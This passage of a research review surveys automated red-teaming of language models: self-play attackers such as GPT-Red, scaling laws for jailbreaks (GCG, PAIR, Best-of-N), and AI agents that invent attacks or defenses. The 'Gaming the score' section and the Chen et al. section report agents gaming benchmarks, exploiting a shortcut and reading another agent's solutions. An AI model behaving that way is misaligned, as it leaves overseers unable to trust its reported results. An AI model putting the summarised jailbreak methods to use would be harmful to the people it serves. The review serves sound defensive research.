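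OpenAI did test GPT-5.6 on material it had held out of training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of work and all of the coding-agent scenarios. The model resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. The attacks were deliberately hard, but many of them still succeeded in some of the tests.

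### The defender moved last

GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. It could still adjust its attacks by querying GPT-5.6, but it could not train against the new model. GPT-5.6 therefore had the advantage of adapting last, which attackers have in a re-test. A fairer test would let GPT-Red train against GPT-5.6 for a while, or use an attacker that had no part in the training.

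OpenAI's evidence from human attackers is encouraging but limited. After correcting one grading error, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 competition dataset, but the attackers had written them for older models.

A rival's test gave very different results. Anthropic ran a newer benchmark from early 2026, which Gray Swan built with two government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 human-written attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 20.8% against GPT-5.5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, the first model trained on the finished GPT-Red's attacks, was almost no safer than its predecessor.

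Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and it tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. GPT-5.5 may also have been hard to improve on, since it had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. Still, the set of attacks was fixed, which usually makes the defender look stronger than it is. The new scenarios include agents that operate a computer through its screen. GPT-Red had less training with images than with text, which might explain some of the result.

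The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, give another reason to doubt that resisting GPT-Red means resisting people.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | Human-written attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but they should rank the models similarly if both tests capture the same kind of robustness. Instead, one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The differences in the GPT-Red column are small and could be noise, but even then, GPT-Red's test does not detect Luna's large weakness to the human-written attacks.

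OpenAI has since run automated red-teaming on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, using its "latest internal red-teaming attackers". Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The overview gives no success rates and doesn't specify whether the attackers had trained against Astra.

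### Injections and jailbreaks

A smaller part of GPT-Red's training covered requests for harmful content. A judge scored the defender's answer by how close it came to a maximally harmful one, and filters rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden information. GPT-5.6 shows little progress against such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, without external safeguards, Sol resists difficult multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before the release. Penligent, a security company, writes that according to the card, the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported.

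Success is easier to measure for injections than for jailbreaks. A program can often check whether an injection worked, for example by looking at whether the data reached the attacker's address. The right behavior is also clear, because the agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the user's task. With a jailbreak, a judge has to decide how harmful an answer is, and the same chemistry question may come from a student or from someone planning an attack. More training then tends to increase over-refusal, as it did in CHASE. GPT-Red is therefore strong evidence for self-play where success is easy to measure, but weak evidence about weapons instructions, where companies most want protection.

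Self-RedTeam and CHASE suggest that the same kind of training can also reduce jailbreaks. But both used small models, and nobody has published a jailbreak result from self-play at GPT-Red's scale.

### A tournament between universities

When one company trains both the attacker and the defender, it chooses which attacks the defender will face. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, teams from different universities build the attackers and defenders. In the first edition, in 2025, red teams built programs that held multi-turn conversations with other teams' coding assistants and tried to get them to produce malicious or insecure code. The defending teams all started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, which Amazon had built for the contest (*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025).

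Automated tools and human experts judged the results. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they assessed how diverse the attacks were and whether the assistants wrote working code, and they penalized assistants that refused too many harmless requests. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship as well as cloud computing credits.

PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won among the defenders, the research institute ACTION reported. AlquistCoder, from the Czech Technical University, came second. The team's paper, *AlquistCoder*, describes a system that first uses a classifier to decide whether a request is harmless, potentially harmful or in a security-sensitive area that needs special care. The system's training follows a written constitution, much like that of Anthropic's classifiers. Among the red teams, Purdue's PurCL combined AI security with program analysis, which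 examines how code behaves, according to Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025).

The organizers added human judges for the finals, partly to offset the limits of the automated scoring. In an interview afterward, CTU's team could not say why it had lost to Illinois, because Amazon hadn't yet released the detailed scores. A ranking alone can't show whether attackers or defenders improved faster over the tournament, since each side's wins depend on how good the other side is.

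A second edition in 2026 moved on to assistants that build whole web applications over many turns. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* made usefulness part of the score for both sides. Each red team also had to build a simulated ordinary user and earned points for how human that user seemed and how useful the resulting applications were. This makes it harder for a defender to win by learning to recognize anyone who behaves like a contest attacker. The University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* lists the finals for September and the announcement of winners for October.

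### When attack research helps the defense

These experiments make the best case that faster attack research can help defenders. Every attack that works on a model is also a training example for it, and a developer who finds it first can use it before release. The developer has better access than most outsiders, with token probabilities, as many queries as it can pay for and no risk of a ban. It can also keep the attacker private. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red for internal use, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reported. (In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the model that learns to defend also learns to attack, which a company might not want in a product.)

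In OpenAI's smaller experiments, better attackers produced better defenders, but the attacks also need to be varied. He et al. found that the attacker with the higher success rate produced the worse training data, and in CHASE the control model learned to resist PAIR and little else. Finding the same weakness faster would probably do little for the defense.

The benefit also depends on compute, which here favors large developers. Hardly any outside attacker could afford a training run the size of GPT-Red's. But many people could train a weaker attacker model, since Markasserithodi and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. They released the defender but not the attacker, though they published the method, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red.

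Only models that a developer is still training benefit from being trained against an automated attacker. When OpenAI replayed GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5 models that had no part in GPT-Red's training, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the older models as on the newer ones. A company can retire an old model or put a new filter in front of it, but not if the weights are public.

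## Studies of how attack and defense scale with compute and capability

Most of the experiments described so far tested one attacker with one budget against one finished defense. Scaling studies vary the resources of one side or both and fit a curve to the results. They can estimate which side gains more from the next doubling of compute, though the estimate may not hold outside the range tested.

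### Attack compute against training compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sides most directly. It tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tests turned these models into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam. Even a tiny model can do this well, and it is easy to check whether an attack worked, because a successful attack makes the classifier's answer wrong. The main attack, GCG, searched for a short string that would flip a correct answer.

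Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, the GCG attack flipped nearly all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers and fewer than 20% of the largest model's. On spam, however, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth its size. Attack compute had a much steadier effect than model size, raising the success rate smoothly on every model.

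The researchers then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

To find the exchange rate, they measured how much compute A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. If the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, then

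A = c × D^s,

where c is a constant and s is the slope of the line. With s = 1, the success rate stays the same when both sides double their spending. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so when both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained. In an invented example with s = 0.5, a defender who spends 100 times as much forces the attacker to spend only ten times as much.

The slope doesn't settle who spends more in total, because the defender pays for training once, while A is the cost of attacking a single input. In one spam test, Howe and colleagues spent 0.001% of a model's original training compute on adversarial training. An attack that cost a tenth as much had succeeded 50% of the time before, and succeeded less than 10% of the time afterward. The defense therefore cost as much as ten such attacks, which is cheap for a service that faces thousands of them. (Attackers can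 share costs too if they find a universal jailbreak, but these attacks were optimized for one input at a time.)

Howe and colleagues also argue that the attacker's advantage could eventually disappear. For the same amount of defense compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model will take more compute than defending it did. Larger models also generalized better when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. But no model resisted the attack reliably when the string came first, and added defense compute helped less when the attack differed from the one used in training.

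This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters and very small amounts of adversarial training. OpenAI's GPT-Red run, which used about as much compute as a production model's reinforcement learning, is far outside that range. The defender in these experiments also used an inefficient method. Howe and colleagues suggest that training on perturbed internal activations, which takes less compute, might shift the slope in the defender's favor.

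### Cheap attacks on larger models

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the trend may not extend to attacks that need less compute. The study tested chat models instead of classifiers and measured the compute needed to make them comply with half of 200 forbidden requests. Besides GCG and PAIR, it tested an attack that picks at random from eight human-written templates. The table gives the compute for two sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request.

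| Attack | Compute, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute, 7 billion parameters | Requests broken within ten queries, small and large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% and 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% and 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% and 94% |

GCG took 20 times as much compute against the larger model, but the templates took only 2.8 times as much. Part of that difference arises because the totals include a judge model that reads every answer. The judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target, which hides some of the increase for attacks that use little compute themselves. The last column doesn't have this problem, and it also shows that the larger model resisted GCG much better but barely resisted the other two attacks, so an attacker who can choose would use a template.

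Attackers can also save compute by searching for suffixes on a small model and using them against a larger one. Suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized on a model with half a billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a different model with eight billion. Searching longer on the small model soon stopped helping.

Their other results make it hard to treat defense compute as a single quantity. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. In Tulu 3, an open model released at several stages of its training, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and 90% after the final stage, even though the developer had spent more compute by then.

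### The capability gap

Models on both sides are also becoming more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 different targets. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to attack. Each attacker ran four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 forbidden requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

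They measured capability by the share of questions a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Averaged over the targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost linearly with its score. For a single target, success depended on the gap between the two scores:

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The median fit over the targets was k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. At equal scores the bracket is zero, and the predicted success rate is about 31%.

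Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, assuming that a person scores 89.8%. That person would succeed 64% of the time against a model that scores 80%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. An attacker model that scores 62%, about as high as the strongest in the study, would succeed about 5% of the time against a target that scores 85%. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 targets predicted results on closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google fairly well, although those models were more capable than every attacker.

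The forecast for human attackers is much less reliable. It treats a person as an attacker model with a certain test score, using the same four methods and 25 tries. Human red-teamers can spend days on one model and reuse what they learn, or get help from a strong attacker model. In 2026, people were still finding universal jailbreaks in models far more capable than those in the study, including GPT-5.6. The scale also magnifies differences near the top of the test, where a rise from 95% to 98% counts as much as a rise from 62% to 81%.

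Training can make a model better at attack or defense than its capability predicts. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse too often. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture weak models trained to be strong attackers, though they note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

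The height of the curve also depends on the test. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used PAIR to have Qwen2.5 7B attack another copy of itself, the attack succeeded on 97% of requests within ten queries, far above the 31% that the median curve gives when attacker and target have equal scores. The two studies used different judges, and Panfilov and colleagues gave every target a safety prompt. The direction of the trend is therefore better supported than any particular percentage.

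If the curve is roughly right, general progress in AI favors whichever side updates its models faster. A company that keeps replacing its model can stay ahead of attackers who rely on weaker open models. If the company keeps using the same model, it becomes easier to jailbreak each time someone releases a stronger open model, even if nobody invents a new attack.

### The power law for repeated attempts

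The simplest way to spend more compute on an attack is to try again. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to a forbidden request, such as altering its capitalization, and resubmitted it until the model complied or they reached N tries. They checked apparent successes by hand. With up to 10,000 tries per request, they got GPT-4o to comply with 89% of 159 requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78%. The rate was 52% for a version of Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers.

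For most of the models, the share of requests broken (the ASR) approximately followed

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

The attack success rate (ASR) against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, so −ln(ASR) fell from 0.89 to 0.25. It fell by a factor of 3.6 for 100 times as many tries, which gives b ≈ 0.28. Another tenfold increase in tries would divide 0.25 by about 1.9, leaving 0.13, so the formula predicts that attacks would succeed on about 88% of requests after 100,000 tries and on 99% after about a billion.

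Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts over a shorter range, using the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

The power law is surprising because the chance that every try fails on a single request should shrink exponentially as tries increase. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that it comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose the chance of success per try is 10% for one request, 1% for a second and 0.01% for a third. The average share broken is 25% after ten tries, 55% after 100, 70% after 1,000 and 88% after 10,000. The easier requests are broken early, and the hardest one keeps the average below 100%. Llama 3 8B without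 circuit breakers had no such very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, what matters is the odds for that request, which can be very different from the average.

Two papers from 2026 give different reasons to doubt the power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fits a model in which each try succeeds with probability e^(−E), where the barrier E varies across requests roughly along a bell curve. Very hard requests are then rarer than a power law requires, and the failure rate falls faster and faster as the number of tries, N, grows. Fits to at most 100 variations of each request predicted the results for 10,000. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved the same way, 88% would be too low an estimate of the success rate for 100,000 tries. However, Biroli tested open models with three to nine billion parameters, and mostly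 added noise to their input vectors, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) suggests a limit to how many requests repeated tries can break. In its tests, some requests broke on nearly every try, while a large share never broke in 100 tries. Fitting the data required adding a group of requests with no chance of breaking. But 100 failures are weak evidence that a request can't be broken, since one with a 1% chance of breaking per try would survive 100 tries 37% of the time.

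Current models also have a few weak spots and many scenarios that are hard to break. In Anthropic's coding test of prompt injections, Claude Opus 5 failed on 0.56% of attempts. If that rate had been the same in every scenario, 200 independent attempts at each would have broken about 67% of the scenarios, but they broke only 13 of 40. Safeguard classifiers can make successful attacks even rarer, as they did in human testing of Anthropic's 2026 system. A company can also notice a Best-of-N attack when an account sends thousands of garbled versions of the same forbidden request.

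### Reasoning time as a defense

The defender can also use more compute when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned under attack (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). The researchers did not adversarially train the models for these tasks or tell them anything about the attacks.

Many of the tasks were simple arithmetic problems. The model had to solve the problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything, such as an order to answer 42. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behavior, and another used an attacker model that learned from up to 25 failed attempts. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. Attacks that hid instructions in web pages gave similar results.

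Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Needing twice as many attempts could discourage a casual user, but an automated attacker can make another dozen for very little money.

Extra reasoning didn't help in several other tests:

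- When an attacker model could reword a forbidden request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed any sign of bad intent, leaving a question that the model's policy allowed.
- A "think less" attack tried to make the model cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
- Some reasoning was unproductive. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case.
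- With enough freely chosen input vectors, which require access to the model's internals, an attacker succeeded almost every time.

Zaremba and colleagues explain the first failure by noting that the judge counted as harmful some answers that the model's policy permitted. This is a fair objection to the measured success rate, but the danger remains because someone seeking help with a weapon can still use a permitted answer. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but many jailbreaks exploit requests for which the rule is unclear.

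*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning greatly improved robustness only in models that were already fairly robust. The paper suggests that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so a developer can get more from the same reasoning time by first training the model on attacks (adversarial training). On this account, longer reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable but can't replace it. A developer pays for adversarial training once, but for longer reasoning in every conversation that uses it.

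## Experiments in which AI agents do the attack or defense research

The scaling studies added compute to attacks and defenses that people had designed. An AI agent that can write and run code might design better ones. Since 2025, researchers have tested this, first for attacks and then for defenses.

### Breaking published defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defenses for image classifiers, a task that security researchers write papers about. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark contains 51 defenses in the code researchers released, and 24 from an online course whose teachers had rewritten published defenses to make them easy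 to analyze.

*Claudini* cites the best results together, 75% on the course exercises and 21% on the researchers' code, but they come from different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defenses in the researchers' code, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. The gap is therefore 62 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Most attempts on real code failed before the attack itself began. The agent had to complete four stages in order. Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form, rewrote 22 of those so that gradients could pass through them, took one gradient step against 13, and repeated that step many times against 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Carlini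 and colleagues had similar trouble when choosing defenses for the benchmark, and couldn't get most of the candidates to run after a few hours of work.

These results therefore mainly reflect programming skill. The agents had to apply standard attacks to unfamiliar code and didn't need to invent anything. The models are also old now, and by 2026 agents were writing and running attack code with little help.

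### The Claudini loop

In *Claudini*, the task was to design a better attack algorithm. The researchers used an autoresearch loop, a format that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had popularized in March 2026 for improving training code. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6. It had the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods, and a script that scored any new method under a fixed compute budget. In each round, the agent:

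1. read the existing methods and their scores;
2. proposed a new method and wrote the code for it;
3. ran it on a few practice targets;
4. used the result to decide what to try next.

Each new method went into the library. The loop ran without supervision, though the researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or started gaming the score. At the end, they tested the methods on targets the agent had never seen.

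In one set of runs, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open safeguard classifier, after practicing on a single forbidden request. In two independent runs of 100 rounds, its best algorithms got 75% and 80% of 40 held-out requests about weapons past the classifier. The best human-designed method got 47.5% past it. The 80% is probably a little high, because the researchers chose each run's best method by its success on those same 40 requests. But the two runs produced very different algorithms with similar results, so luck is unlikely to explain much of the agent's lead over the human-designed method.

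In the other main experiment, the agent practiced only on making three small open models produce random tokens. The researchers then used its best algorithm for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 held-out tasks, while the best human-designed method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%. An earlier version of *Claudini* gave 56% for the best baseline, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Because the agent had not practiced on that model or on prompt injection, the result is good evidence that it had found a better general search method.

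### Tuning, the library and new ideas

To check whether adjusting settings alone could match the agent's results, the researchers ran Optuna, a standard tuning program, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. The agent's sixth experiment beat the best of those 2,500 trials. The table gives the loss on random targets for one small model, where lower is better for the attacker.

| Algorithm | Practice targets | New targets |
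|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Best earlier method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best from GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best from GPT-5.5, excluding a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best from Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The results depended heavily on the agent. GLM-5.1 did worse than the tuning program, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude.

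The agents also depended heavily on earlier human work. When the researchers supplied only GCG and internet access instead of the library, Claude's practice loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude found a published attack derived from GCG online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. Without the library, Claude did worse than a tuning program that had the library but no understanding of attacks. These were single runs, but the differences are large.

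With the library, most of the progress came from merging parts of published methods and tuning the result. Claude's best algorithm combined two of its own earlier hybrids, and it tried 46 further versions that changed only the settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect the loop is part of the reason, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a person would test parts of an attack. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Much of the human research on GCG since 2023 has also combined and adjusted known parts, and the agents did that work better than people had.

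### Gaming the score

Late in one of the safeguard runs, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It made the attack text longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from its previous best answer. The training loss fell sharply, but the results on held-out requests didn't improve.

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a way to start the random-token search with most of the work already done. This shortcut also worked on new targets, because they had the same loophole as the practice ones. Its loss of 0.04 there was better than that of any legitimate algorithm in the table. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut and left it out of their main comparison. The shortcut also did worse than the tuned human-designed methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B. In another run, GPT-5.5 detected that a Claude agent was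 using the same chips, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

These incidents did little damage because people were watching and the final tests were hard to fake, since they checked whether an attack worked on a new model.

### Agents that explain why an attack worked

Other researchers have applied the loop to attacks in ordinary language instead of gradient searches. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that writes jailbreaks. After each edit, the program goes through a fixed test in which it attacks several models and three judges score the answers. The agent keeps or reverts the edit based on the score.

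In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to attack the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which ran models from MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own. They wanted findings that would remain useful after a product changed. Before each attack, one agent had to state why it expected a weakness, what condition made the weakness possible and what evidence would disprove the explanation. Other agents wrote the attack and compared the outcome with the prediction, and a critic reviewed the whole record every ten rounds.

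An explanation enters the final collection after at least three confirmations, including at least one attack that worked, if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

The loop collects an explanation if three of four tests confirm it (a score of 0.67), but not if only three of five do (0.57). It collected 117 explanations this way. The largest group concerns agents that fail to check whether someone has authorized a request.

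Mao and colleagues then allowed one attack on each held-out task, with no feedback. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for an adapted version of AutoRISE, the best of five automated baselines. The improvement over the attacks published with the three benchmarks was smaller, since those averaged 37.0% and did slightly better than the new attacks on one benchmark. The research agent also ran on stronger models than those that wrote most of the baseline attacks. In a rerun against one target, with the same model for the agent and the baselines and without AutoRISE, the agent led by 11 points on one benchmark and one point on another, and had no lead on the third.

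The critic's effect on generalization may be the most useful finding. In one setting, removing the critic barely changed the success rate during the search (74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered it on held-out tasks by 17.8 points. A working attack was therefore poor evidence that the agent had understood the weakness.

The researchers also used the explanations to repair the weaknesses. They wrote a patch for each group of explanations, such as a check for authorization before a sensitive action. Together the patches cut the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points, to about 35%, while the best general-purpose defense left it at about 49%. But this was a static test, because the researchers replayed attacks written before the patches existed.

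### Agents that invent training methods

Agents that design and improve defenses are harder to find in the literature. Four searches of 2026 preprints and one general web search found four such systems. A search this small will have missed some, and one of the four papers cites two similar projects.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the closest counterpart to Claudini. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including compliance with jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each agent read a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then had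 about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model, and a separate program scored it. Each team worked for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents maximize the geometric mean of these shares, so they can't ignore a benchmark. A method that achieves 90%, 60% and 50% on three benchmarks scores 65%, but one that achieves 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero. The program also rejects methods that clearly worsen the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

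The best methods scored 67% on jailbreaks and 79% on prompt injection. They also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark, which for jailbreaks used an unfamiliar kind of attack, and when applied to a larger model. Experienced safety researchers submitted seven ideas for the jailbreak problem, each after up to eight hours of work. The best idea scored 10%, which the agents passed after 14.5 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, those hours cost roughly $290 plus the cost of chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. However, the researchers had one try each and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

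The agents worked much as they had in *Claudini*. For jailbreaks, they combined two published approaches, extra safety training and direct editing of the model's refusal direction. On a different problem, removing the literature survey cut their score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though in a single run. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the reported methods came from the 39 attempts.

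The tests are the weak point. The jailbreak benchmarks are fixed sets of attacks, including some that other researchers had made with PAIR. Chen and colleagues also ran audits in which another model invents new scenarios over several turns, and the trained models did better in nearly all of them. These audits are more demanding than a fixed test, but an auditor looking for bad behavior in general is much weaker than an attacker optimizing against one defense. The usefulness checks also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where several earlier defenses did badly.

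### Agents that rewrite a defense after each failure

The other three systems leave the model's weights alone. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite the software around an agent. It can edit both a written security policy that the agent reads and the rules that block certain actions. After each batch of attacks, one model decides whether the policy or the rules should have stopped each failure, and another makes the repair.

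On held-out tasks, the rewritten defenses cut the success rates of four kinds of static attack from 20–66% to 1–15%. Ruan and colleagues found less consistent gains against attacks that adapt to the defense. An attacker that spread its goal over a series of harmless-looking steps succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 30.9% with no added defense. One that kept refining a single prompt succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% with no added defense and 30.1% with the best defense written by people.

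That second attacker wasn't very strong. Against the undefended agent, it succeeded much less often than the static attacks of the same general kind, which worked 66% of the time. Against the rewritten defense, it succeeded about twice as often as they did, because the automated repairs had cut the static attacks' success rate by about four-fifths and this attacker's by only about a quarter.

Here too, the results depended on which model made the repairs. GPT-5.5's repairs cut one attack's success rate from 63.9% to 20.3%, but they also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent finished while under attack from 57.8% to 7.2%. With GLM-5.2's repairs, the attack succeeded less often and the repaired agent finished 85.9% of the tasks.

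*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi et al., 2026) reports the best results against adaptive attacks. After each task, a judge reads the transcript. If the agent did something harmful, a model writes a general rule about what to look for and how to respond, and the program adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions in later tasks. The method is close to a defensive version of AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies from its successful attacks. Le and colleagues tested it against AutoDAN-Turbo itself and X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

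| Agent's model | AutoDAN-Turbo, undefended | AutoDAN-Turbo, with rules | X-Teaming, undefended | X-Teaming, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% | 17.8% | 50.0% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.3% | 7.1% | 15.6% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% | 10.4% | 28.1% | 10.5% |

The attackers could query the defended agent and revise their prompts, so the test was adaptive. But the system was also learning during the test. It started each benchmark with no rules and wrote new ones whenever an attack succeeded, so most of the requests came after it had seen the same attack program. In a control experiment with GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues stopped the learning after 100 requests. X-Teaming's overall success rate was 13.4%, compared with 9.4% when learning continued and 23.4% with no defense. The frozen rules therefore kept about 70% of the benefit, at least against an attacker the system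 had encountered while learning. Le and colleagues expect the rules to work less well against very different attacks.

The rules made the agent slightly less useful. On one benchmark, its score on harmless tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, partly because some legitimate tasks involve steps that look harmful, and the judge turned those into rules too. An attacker can also try to poison a memory that learns from attacks.

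The newest of the four, *GuardrailAgent* (2026), updates its own store of knowledge about jailbreaks and screens both inputs and outputs. It detected 93.9% of attacks from more than ten known families. That figure alone is weak evidence of how the defense would do against an attacker who studied it, given the re-tests of other defenses with similar scores on known attacks.

### Why attack research looks further ahead

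Agents on both sides have beaten human-designed methods on tests they couldn't see, but the attack results are more convincing. Claudini's algorithm succeeded on 50 out of 50 injections, and nothing anyone tries later will change that result. The defenses were tested only against fixed sets of attacks or attack programs that people had designed, so a stronger attack might still beat them.

Defenders' lack of a good success signal probably explains much of this difference. The earlier version of *Claudini* argued that attack research suits automation because it has strong starting points and constant numerical feedback. Defenders have starting points too, and Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve, but that score left out the attacker's response. Including it would take far more compute. Their agents scored 152 methods for the jailbreak problem, and running a 100-round search like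 Claudini's against each one would have taken 15,200 attack experiments. Testing only the finalists this way would take much less compute, but the agents would still have spent the whole search improving a score that ignores adaptive attackers. Ruan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their defenses improved most against the kind of attack that guided the repairs.

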